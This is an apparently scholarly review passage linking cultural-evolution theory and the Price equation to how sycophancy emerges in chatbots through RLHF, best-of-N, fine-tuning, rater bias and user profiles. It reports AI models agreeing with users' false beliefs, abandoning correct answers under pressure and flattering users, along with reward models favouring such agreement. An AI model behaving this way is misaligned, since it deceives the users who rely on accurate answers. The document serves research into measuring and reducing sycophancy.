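### Change without selection

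In these models, some traits spread because their carriers gain more converts. But culture can also change in a consistent direction when every version of a trait gains the same number. Boyd and Richerson call one such process guided variation, in which people alter a trait on purpose before they pass it on. A cook who finds a recipe too salty may halve the salt and teach the new version. If every cook did this, recipes would become less salty even though no recipe had attracted more learners than another. In the Price equation, the copying term would account for the whole change.

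The alteration need not be deliberate. Dan Sperber proposed the idea of cultural attraction in 1996, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. People usually remember parts of a story and rebuild the rest. Because their minds work in similar ways, their versions converge on certain forms, such as the standard version of a folktale. *The Trouble with Cultural Evolution*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, contrasts selection, as when parents pick a baby's name from the names in use, with attraction, as when people retell Cinderella. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber treat selection as one special form of attraction in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*

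These processes are hard to distinguish by their results. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five in the previous generation. In one simulation, singers of simple songs attracted more learners. In another, learners chose their teachers at random, but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, learners preferred singers of complex songs, but forgot so much that their own songs came out simpler. Songs became simpler at almost the same pace in all three simulations, though selection favoured simplicity in only one and opposed it in another.

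Experiments can separate the two forces. In a transmission chain, each person hears a story and retells it to the next. Each version has exactly one successor, so there is no selection, yet Nettle cites chains in which grammatical regularities and familiar rhythms emerged within a few steps. Eriksson and Coultas measured both forces in stories with disgusting content, recording which stories people chose to read and, separately, how people changed a story when retelling it. Both the choices and the changes favoured disgust.

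So similar texts in many places may all derive from one popular source, or many people (or AI personas) may have rebuilt the same theme independently. To show selection, a researcher would have to trace which texts later writers drew on and find that texts with the trait had more successors. Even that would not show that readers liked the trait itself. *Five clarifications about cultural evolution* (2013) points out that useless or harmful practices can hitchhike on useful ones, much as a neutral gene can spread because it sits beside a beneficial one.

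### Memes and their critics

Richard Dawkins introduced the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture that people copy from one another, such as a tune or a catchphrase. He argued that memes are replicators, like genes, and that a meme can spread because people readily copy it, even if it doesn't benefit them.

Critics object that culture doesn't come in such units. A meme might be a religion, a prayer or one line of a prayer. One reply is that the Price equation needs only a measurable trait, such as the complexity of a song, and a record of who influenced whom. Nettle grants this but doubts that the record usually exists. Two colleagues who revise a theory by email influence each other repeatedly, so neither is the other's ancestor. A researcher could treat each draft as the individual, since later drafts cannot influence earlier ones. But hundreds of texts may have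 influenced a draft, and Nettle cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that with too many parents there are no parents at all.

Some parts of culture are copied accurately, despite another objection that people copy so badly that a meme would lose any advantage within a few retellings. The objection holds for many stories, but children learn the sounds of their native language accurately and rarely change them much afterwards, and a printed text can be copied exactly. Random errors also tend to cancel out in a population's average, although errors that all run the same way can outweigh selection, as they did for the singers who forgot the complex parts.

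Critics also call cultural fitness circular, because if the fittest ideas are the ones that spread, fitness can't explain why they spread. Defenders of cultural evolution such as Joseph Henrich agree that nobody should infer fitness from success alone. It has to be worked out another way, as when Tanaka and colleagues calculate it from how long people display a remedy and how soon they give it up. But the result can depend on what one counts. In Nettle's example, a populist policy appeals to people when they first hear it but loses its appeal once they argue about it. The policy is fit if one counts the people it first attracts, but not if one counts those who still support it after the argument.

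These objections weaken memetics as a general theory of culture more than they weaken the study of particular traits. A chain letter, for example, has a fixed text and identifiable copies, and a researcher can count how many each recipient sends on.

### How culture differs from a pathogen

A new virus particle usually gets its genes from one parent strain, with few errors. A cultural trait's ancestry is harder to trace because a person may combine a habit from several sources. The trait also loses carriers more easily because a person may later drop the habit.

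Cultural traits also differ from parasites in how variation arises. Mutations occur regardless of whether they help the parasite, so biologists can usually credit selection when a useful feature develops. People often change a cultural trait because they can see what is wrong with it. A community that recognises a danger can remove the harmful part of a ritual in one generation, without waiting for a safer version to outcompete it. Advertisers can make a harmful habit more attractive just as quickly.

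Cultural traits also depend less on their hosts' survival. When someone with a harmful belief dies, their books and recordings may continue to persuade people of it, much as durable spores continue to infect new hosts. A trait can also die out without its carriers dying, because people can abandon a belief.

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) argues that cultural traits tend to disappear when they undermine the communities that sustain them. This has given people weak protection against the most destructive traits, which Sahoo fears AI will remove. Citing Brinkmann and colleagues (2023) on machine culture, Sahoo describes AI systems as actively producing, selecting and transmitting culture by writing stories, choosing what people see and taking part in the conversations that shape people's values. If such systems passed on a trait through their training data, it could outlast the human community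 it harmed. Sahoo offers no measurements of this, and in the main example, Bing's "Sydney" persona, much of the spread still depended on people provoking the behaviour and writing about it.

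## How optimising a reward makes a trait more common

Selection on a chatbot can begin before anyone uses it, while its developer trains it to earn a high reward. At this stage, researchers can calculate how much more common a trait should become. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) do this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for one form of sycophancy, agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed. They analyse both the reward that people's comparisons of responses produce and how training on that reward changes a model.

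### From comparisons to a changed model

Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that the answer is probably yes. The model could give many different responses, some agreeing and some correcting the mistake. Raters compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response y a score r(y), so that the chance of raters preferring y to another response y′ is

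1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores 0.5 higher than another wins 62% of the time.

The developer then trains the chatbot's model to produce responses with higher scores. If only the score counted, the model could end up repeating a single response, so the developer usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model, meaning the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A large β therefore means a weak penalty and strong optimisation. The probabilities that best balance reward against penalty are

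new(y) = base(y) × e^(βr(y))/Z

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's responses.

Suppose 30% of the base model's responses agree with the false claim and the rest correct it, and each agreeing response scores 0.5 more than any correction. At β = 2, an agreeing response gets e¹ ≈ 2.72 times the weight of a correction. The ratio of agreement to correction rises from 30:70 to about 82:70, so about 54% of responses now agree.

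| Share that agrees before training | After training at β = 2 | After training at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% |

A 62% majority among raters can thus turn a minority habit into the model's usual behaviour, but only if the model already showed it fairly often. If the base model never gives a response, optimising the reward won't produce it, however well it would have scored.

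### The change as a covariance

The same calculation works for any measurable trait of a response. Let g(y) be the trait's value, for instance 1 if the response agrees and 0 if it doesn't. After training, the mean of g is the base model's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old mean gives the central theorem of Shapira and colleagues:

change in the mean of g = Cov(g, e^(βr))/Z

with the covariance taken over the base model's responses. For a yes-or-no trait with share p, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average weight between responses with and without the trait. In the example at β = 2, that is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 = 0.361. Dividing by Z, which is 1.516, gives a rise of 0.238, from 30% to 54%. At a starting share of 1%, p(1 − p) is only 0.0099, so the rise is small. A base model that almost always corrects a particular mistake is therefore fairly safe even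 from a reward that favours agreement.

This is the selection term of the Price equation, with e^(βr) as fitness. The equation's other term, for changes during copying, is zero because each response is a fixed text, so one that agreed with the user before training still agrees afterwards. Fitness here determines how a response's probability changes rather than how many offspring it has, so a response with twice the average fitness becomes twice as probable.

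Traits can hitchhike here too, as flattery would if raters preferred detailed answers and the base model's detailed answers tended to flatter.

The Price equation's connection to learning extends beyond RLHF. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives natural selection and many machine-learning algorithms from the equation. It defines fitness as the growth that actually occurred, whether or not that growth matched performance. Applied to responses, this means the change in a trait is always a covariance between the trait and growth. It is uncertain whether growth in a real training run follows e^(βr).

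### How closely training follows the formula

Biologists and game theorists describe selection with the replicator equation, in which a type's share grows in proportion to its current share times the amount by which its payoff exceeds the average. Shapira and colleagues prove that slightly increasing the optimisation strength β changes a trait's mean in proportion to the trait's covariance with reward among the model's current responses. This is the replicator equation with β in place of time.

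Others had already published the link between reward training and replicator dynamics. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, used it to design a learning method for games such as poker. The version with separate rounds multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its payoff and then rescales, as the formula for the trained model does. The β values of successive rounds on the same reward therefore add up. If a developer trains at β = 2, takes the result as the new base model and trains at β = 2 again, agreement reaches 76%, the same as in one round at β = 4.

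*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) applies a similar equation to several methods for training language models. The penalty for leaving the base model increasingly holds a response back as it becomes more common than it was at first, which is why agreement in the example stops at 54%. The equation also includes random noise because each training step uses a limited batch of responses. This noise has the same form as chance changes in a small biological population, and under some training methods it can let one of two equally good responses displace the other.

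The replicator equation is a simplification. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses it because it is easy to solve, but notes that standard training updates follow a different course. Hennes and colleagues explain that standard training multiplies each update by the action's probability, so rare actions become more common only slowly. With two possible responses, growth is proportional to p(1 − p) under the replicator equation and to the square of that under standard training. Agreement with a probability of 1% therefore grows about a twentieth as fast as agreement with a probability of 30% under the replicator equation, and about a 450th as fast under standard training. Both processes would reach the same endpoint if training went on long enough, but a developer may stop well before then.

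The theorem also assumes that training finds the best probabilities for each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one can change its behaviour on others. The analysis of raters' choices assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. With limited data, a reward model makes mistakes, and under strong optimisation the model being trained can learn to exploit them.

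### When raters' choices favour agreement

When optimisation is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so agreement becomes more common if the average agreeing response scores higher than the average correction. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap to "mixed pairs", in which raters choose between an agreeing response and a correcting one. The bias statistic is the log-odds that the agreeing response wins, averaged over all mixed pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, this statistic equals the gap in mean scores. If the agreeing response has a 62% chance of winning every mixed pair, the statistic is about 0.5, the gap in the example.

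Because the statistic averages log-odds, a few responses that lose badly can outweigh many that win narrowly. Suppose 80% of agreeing responses are mild and beat a correction 70% of the time, while the other 20% are effusive and win only 2% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 56% of mixed pairs, yet their average score is 0.10 lower than that of corrections. Weak optimisation would therefore make the model agree less, even though raters usually chose agreement.

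In this example, however, that reversal lasts only until β reaches about 0.06. Once stronger optimisation has nearly eliminated the gushing responses, their low scores no longer matter, and the mild ones become more common. At β = 1, agreement has risen from 30% to 44%. Raters who strongly dislike crude flattery could therefore end up selecting for a subtler kind.

High scores matter more as β grows, and this can also favour correction. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the remaining tenth score 3. Corrections average only 0.3, so agreement rises at first, from 30% to 34% at β = 0.5. By β = 2, the high-scoring corrections dominate and agreement has fallen to 7%. The gap in average scores is therefore a reliable guide only when optimisation is weak.

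Human preferences may also not fit any set of scores, because people can prefer A to B and B to C, yet prefer C to A. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses and inconsistent preferences, where the bias statistic is 0.32 in favour of agreement but the fitted reward model scores agreement slightly lower on average. They prove that this cannot happen when the bias is large compared with the reward model's errors.

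Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as chatbot users do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. Checking whether raters agree with each other may not reveal the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias and therefore agree on the wrong choice.

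This theory does not imply that RLHF always increases sycophancy, as the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also stresses. Under the same formula, sycophancy becomes rarer when raters reward correction.

### Keeping the best of several responses

A developer can also use a reward model without training the chatbot further. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot produces N responses to a prompt, and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose again that 30% of responses agree with the user, and that an agreeing response outscores a correction 60% of the time. With N = 2, both responses agree 9% of the time. One agrees and the other corrects 42% of the time, and the agreeing one wins 60% of those cases, or 25% of the total. The user therefore sees agreement 34% of the time, up from 30%.

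For any N, the change in a trait is

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than the one in question. Unlike the formula for training, this one describes the actual procedure exactly, apart from ties. Only the ranking matters, so a response with an enormous score gains no more than one that narrowly comes first. Best-of-N also has a ceiling, because it can't select a trait that none of the N responses has. With N = 32, a trait found in 1% of responses can reach at most 28%.

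### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement in practice. They used factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. They then scored all 128 with public reward models that other developers had trained on human comparisons.

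On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score, which the paper calls a positive reward tilt. On most prompts, responses that corrected the user scored higher on average. The proportions were similar for reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion weights, and the "Are you sure?" challenges produced slightly more tilt toward agreement.

The researchers next used the tilt to predict behaviour. They applied best-of-N selection to responses from a different chatbot model, which was not told to agree with users or correct them. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive tilt and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This shows that a tilt measured on one model's responses carries over to another's. The experiment is a weaker test of the whole theory, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to select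 the responses.

They also compared one model before and after RLHF, and found more sycophancy afterwards. Sycophancy can increase even when most prompts tilt toward correction, because the overall change also depends on how large the tilts are and how often the model agreed to begin with.

The instructions could have distorted the measured tilt. A model that supports the user may also write more warmly or confidently, and the reward model may have been scoring that tone. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also left little to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

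In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five more recent reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, and found that a bias toward sycophancy persists despite earlier efforts to remove it.

### Penalising agreement

If the reward favours agreement, a developer can subtract something to compensate. Shapira and colleagues propose replacing the reward r with

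r − λA

on prompts where the user's belief is false. A is 1 if the response agrees and 0 if it does not, and λ is the size of the penalty. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt. It is zero if training would not increase agreement anyway. Otherwise it is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(βr) among agreeing and correcting responses. In the example, λ is 0.5, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreement. The share stays at 30%, while training can still favour the clearer corrections over the muddled ones. Among all models that agree no more than the base model does, the result is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced. It is not a cure for sycophancy that was there from the start, since the model still agrees with the false claim 30% of the time.

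Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper also describes a single penalty for all of them. An earlier experiment supports the general approach. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe, a simple classifier of a reward model's internal activity, to detect sycophantic responses. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward and ran best-of-N selection, with N up to 32, on comments about 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Larger N made the comments depend more on the user's opinion under the original reward, but less once the penalty was applied.

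The method depends on the detector's accuracy, and agreement can be hard to detect when it consists of a sympathetic framing or a missing objection. Suppose the detector in the worked example misses a fifth of agreeing responses, so that 6% of all responses agree but go unpenalised. At β = 4, these grow to 32% of the total, and overall agreement reaches 49%. That is still better than the 76% with no penalty, but training has selected for the kind of agreement that the detector misses.

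The detector must also distinguish agreement with a false claim from agreement with a true one. The poem experiment largely avoided this problem, because a user's liking for a poem does not make it good or bad. Fein and colleagues tried to correct biases in reward models by removing a single direction from the models' internal activity. This worked for biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers, but sycophancy was harder to remove. They suggest that such biases are entangled with signs of real quality, so removing one direction may only shift the bias elsewhere.

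*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward into five parts. These reward a model for resisting pressure, following the evidence provided, changing its position when the evidence changes, avoiding vague agreement and, on factual questions, being correct. Each training question comes with two opposing sets of evidence and with users who claim different degrees of authority. The reward compares the model's answer under pressure with its answer to the same evidence without pressure, so the method can be used for matters of opinion, where nobody can label the user's view as false. But if the model's answer without pressure was wrong, the model earns reward for sticking to it.

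The parts seem to control different behaviours. When the researchers removed the part for resisting pressure, the model's answers shifted about five times as much under pressure, while its other scores changed little. On a separate test in which users suggest wrong answers, the full method reduced sycophancy by about 16 percentage points in each of five models, but every model still gave in more than half the time. In Llama 3.1, for example, the rate fell from 71.5% to 55%.

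Gains were smaller on the researchers' own measure of how often a model keeps its position under pressure, which rose by 1.2 points on factual questions and 2.4 on opinions. Many models were already above 90%, so there was little room to improve. The training did not help when users showed they were emotionally invested in their opinion. It also did not make models less likely to accept a question's faulty premise or to endorse a user's conduct uncritically. The training had rewarded resistance to claims of authority, and neither of those habits depends on such claims.

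## Which stages of training and use produce sycophancy

If a model already flatters people before anyone rates its answers, raters' choices explain less of the sycophancy that users encounter. For several years, researchers mostly attributed sycophancy to those choices.

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) includes an early set of tests of sycophancy. In each test item, a user describes their background and states an opinion, then asks the model a question about it with two possible answers. Larger models repeated the user's opinion more often.

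In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more natural requests. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it and less when the user claimed to dislike it. They also gave up correct answers under mild pressure. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

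To look for a cause, the researchers analysed HH-RLHF, a public set of preference data from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and estimated how much each feature influenced the raters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest influences, but no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6%. Raters also favoured truthful responses.

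The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. These endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked the best of 4,096 attempts for each one.

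Sharma and colleagues found mixed evidence that preference training causes sycophancy, though many later papers cited their work as evidence that it does. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became rarer. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so they inferred that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute as well.

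### Three models at every stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed up on that inference in *Don't Blame The Preferences* with three small models, SmolLM3 (3 billion weights), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). The models' developers had published a copy of each after every stage of training, along with most of the training data.

All three models went through SFT and then preference training with direct preference optimization (DPO) or a variant of it, neither of which needs a separate reward model. DPO adjusts the weights to make each preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then went through a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

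The researchers used three benchmarks, which cover facts, opinions and personal conduct:

- SycEval asks maths and medical questions and then disputes the model's answer, with arguments that range from a simple contradiction to a made-up citation. The score is the share of these challenges that turn a right answer into a wrong one.
- The opinion test uses the items by Perez and colleagues. The score is how often the model sides with the user, so 50% is neutral.
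- ELEPHANT uses requests for advice, loaded statements, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. An automated judge records whether the response validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. The score here is an average of four such rates.

| Test | Model | After pre-training | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
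|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Facts | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Facts | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Conduct | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Conduct | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
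| Conduct | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Across all nine, including the decreases, the average change was only 0.3 points.

The earlier stages had different effects on different tests. After pre-training alone, the models sided with the user's opinion 71–72% of the time, which fits the idea that a model predicts that people in a conversation will share opinions. On personal conduct, SFT made the largest difference. Before SFT, 37–47% of coherent advice responses validated the user's feelings, and after it 65–84% did. Human volunteers did so in 19% of their answers. On factual questions, all three models were less sycophantic after SFT than after pre-training alone, but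 the pre-training scores are less reliable because models at that stage often produce malformed text.

Two of the results on opinions don't fit the general pattern. Preference training added 7.2 points for Tülu 3, mostly on philosophy questions, where agreement rose from 77% to 90%. For OLMo 3 it added only 2.2 points, but the last stage of reinforcement learning added another 11.7. The reward in that stage depends on checkable answers, so raters' preference for agreement cannot be the direct cause of the increase, and the actual cause remains unclear.

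The averages also hide changes in the kind of sycophancy. On the Reddit posts where other readers judged that the poster had behaved badly, preference training raised the share of OLMo 3's responses that validated the poster's feelings from 74% to 88%, and the share that avoided direct guidance from 66% to 84%. But the share that accepted the poster's framing fell from 88% to 71%. When SmolLM3 had to give only a verdict on the same posts, preference training cut the share in which it sided with the poster from 82% to 54%. These effects were sizeable, but they partly cancelled out in the overall scores.

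Selection also has less room to increase a trait that is already very common. A reward gap that would raise agreement from 30% to 54% would raise it from 92%, SmolLM3's level on opinions, to only 97%. This ceiling cannot explain the whole result, because most of the other scores had plenty of room to rise.

### What the training data reward

Yang and colleagues then looked for sycophancy in the training data. For each model, they compared internal activity on sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to the opinion questions. The average difference was a direction in the model's activity that they could use to score training examples. To check this direction, they shifted each model's activity along it while the model answered new questions. SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 became clearly more sycophantic, but OLMo 3 hardly changed.

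Yang and colleagues conclude that SFT exposes a model to more sycophancy than preference training does, because the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets. Average sycophancy scores were similar for SFT and preference examples in two of the three model families, and somewhat higher for preference examples in OLMo 3.

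That comparison is less informative than it looks. The effect of SFT depends on how sycophantic the examples are, while the effect of preference training depends on the difference between the preferred response and the rejected one. If both flatter the user equally, the pair doesn't train the model to flatter more. In all three families, the preferred responses did score higher than the rejected ones, so the preference data selected for whatever the direction measures, even though the net effect on the benchmarks was small.

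The direction may also measure things other than sycophancy. The highest-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consist of school maths problems about people such as "Mr. Johnson", which have little to do with flattery. Pushing models strongly along the direction also made them answer "Agree" to opinion questions, even when agreeing with the user meant answering "Disagree".

In terms of the Price equation, SFT resembles migration rather than selection among a model's own responses, since responses written elsewhere enter the population and change its average. But selection may have shaped those responses earlier. Other language models wrote many of the SFT examples, and those models had already been through preference training. If they had learned from raters to flatter, the resulting sycophancy would appear here as a product of SFT. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this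 out.

### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

A preference for agreement is not always a preference for sycophancy, since a good response agrees with a user who claims that the Earth orbits the Sun. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore built an automated grader that first judges whether the user's claim is sound, then rates the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags only responses that fail to challenge a claim that needs correcting. On a test set of 299 responses, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

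The researchers, who work at Meta, applied the grader to three sets of human preference data. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. For Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values, annotators in five countries chose among four responses. The table shows how often the preferred response was more or less agreeable than the rejected one. The last column counts only unwarranted agreement.

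| Preference data | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin in points | Margin for unwarranted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

Much of the preference for agreeable responses came from cases where the user was right. For valid factual claims, the margin was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The datasets differed most on invalid claims about morals or relationships, where the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters have no general taste for flattery, and that the preference for agreement depends on the claims, the raters and their instructions.

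The small margins for unwarranted agreement understate the pressure on a model, because in 80–87% of pairs the grader flagged both responses or neither, so the raters' choice could not favour or punish the trait. In the remaining pairs, raters preferred the flagged response 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. By the formula for reward training, if a flagged response had a 58% chance of winning every such pair, training at β = 2 would raise unwarranted agreement from 30% to 45%. With the Chatbot Arena figure it would rise to about 40%, and with the Community Alignment figure it would barely change.

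These projections are rough. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on any of the three datasets. Their grader flagged 42% of responses in a sample where two other graders flagged 31% and 32%, so the labels are far from settled. The flagged responses may also have won because they were clearer or more detailed, in which case the unwarranted agreement merely accompanied those qualities.

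Rewarding a model for agreeing with true claims could similarly teach it to agree with claims in general. But a developer who penalised all agreement would teach the model to challenge valid claims, which raters dislike. In Chatbot Arena, preferred responses were 4.1 points less likely than rejected ones to challenge a valid claim.

The contrast on moral claims fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, as Chatbot Arena's voters do. But the datasets also contain different questions and responses, which could also explain the contrast.

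*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that prolonged stress may change which responses raters reward, perhaps toward emotionally intense or quickly validating ones. Suppose half of all labels come from strained raters who choose the more comforting response 70% of the time, and the rest from raters who choose it 50% of the time. The data will then show a 60% preference for comfort, however many labels the company collects. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of strain concerns moderators of harmful content, and it is unclear how far it applies to people who compare chatbot responses.

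### Automated judges and their instructions

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant rubrics, the written instructions that an automated judge follows, could reward sycophancy. From a list of 3,602 values, they chose 20 that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked a language model to write a rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony nevertheless rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

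For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with a rubric that favoured the value and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained on the opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. For every value, the copy trained to show it agreed inappropriately more often than the copy trained on its opposite. The average gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.

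This is good evidence that a judge's preferences can change how common sycophancy is, because the two copies in each pair started from the same model and trained on the same prompts, and only the judge's instructions differed. However, the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary rubrics, because the researchers picked values likely to produce it. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, some rubrics increased unwarranted agreement and others, such as one emphasising "realistic expectations", reduced it.

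### How warmth brings sycophancy with it

A company may select or train for a trait that seems harmless and get sycophancy as well. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this with five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They rewrote the chatbot's responses in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained each model on the rewritten responses with supervised fine-tuning, without comparing responses or rewarding agreement.

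Training the models to be warm raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as answering medical questions and resisting conspiracy theories. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports a lower average increase of 7.4 points for questions with nothing added. The increase was 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, so that a correct answer meant contradicting them, and about 12 when they expressed an emotion as well.

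Several checks point to warmth as the cause of the higher error rates. Two of the models received the same training with responses rewritten in a cold, direct style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. Almost all the warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply damaged them. Telling a model to be warm, without further training, also raised error rates, though less consistently.

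These experiments show what could follow if users selected for warmth, but not whether users do. Raters who liked a friendly manner could make a model more likely to confirm false claims, even if they had no wish to hear those claims confirmed. The cause would then be harder to find, because an audit of the preference data for unwarranted agreement might show no bias. The result also fits the persona account, in which training on one behaviour can produce related ones.

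### What changes during use

The same model can be more sycophantic with one user than with another. Many chatbots store a profile of the user and place it before each request. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a set of questions designed to invite unwarranted agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of an invented user. The profile raised unwarranted agreement in every model, by 6.97 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

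A profile of someone else had little effect, so extra text in that position did not cause the increase. The profile mattered less when a long conversation separated it from the question. With a long series of maths, science and coding questions in between, unwarranted agreement was only 2.4 points above the level with no profile or conversation. Personal conversation without any profile also raised unwarranted agreement by about 2 points, even if it was with a different person. Real profiles may have smaller effects, because invented people state their preferences more clearly and consistently than real users do.

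The user's manner also affects sycophancy. Without a profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately in 34% of cases where the user seemed to want validation and in 14% of cases where the user invited criticism.

No weights change in these experiments, so the increase does not come from selection, although it could be mistaken for selection. If a company added profiles to its chatbot and its responses then became more flattering, the cause could be the new feature rather than anything the model had learned from users' reactions. A company that tests its models without profiles may also underestimate how sycophantic they will be in use.

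Measured rates of sycophancy also depend on the form of the test. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that reason about images by challenging answers they had first gotten right. On average, the models adopted a wrong answer 58% of the time when the user plainly stated it, but only 24% of the time when the user expressed strong conviction. Grok 4.2 gave in to 37% of challenges that came with the question and 11% of those that came after it had answered. Sycophancy is clearly still present in recent commercial models, but rates from different benchmarks cannot show whether it has become more common since 2023. Researchers would need to give successive models the same test under the same conditions to find out.

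### One round of training on fixed data

The stage-by-stage results make it hard to argue that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in every model. They are weaker evidence about commercial chatbots that learn from their users. Yang and colleagues studied models with at most 8 billion weights, and the developers had assembled the preference data before training began, so no user's reaction to the finished model affected its training. A language model, rather than people, judged one of OLMo 3's four sets of preference pairs.

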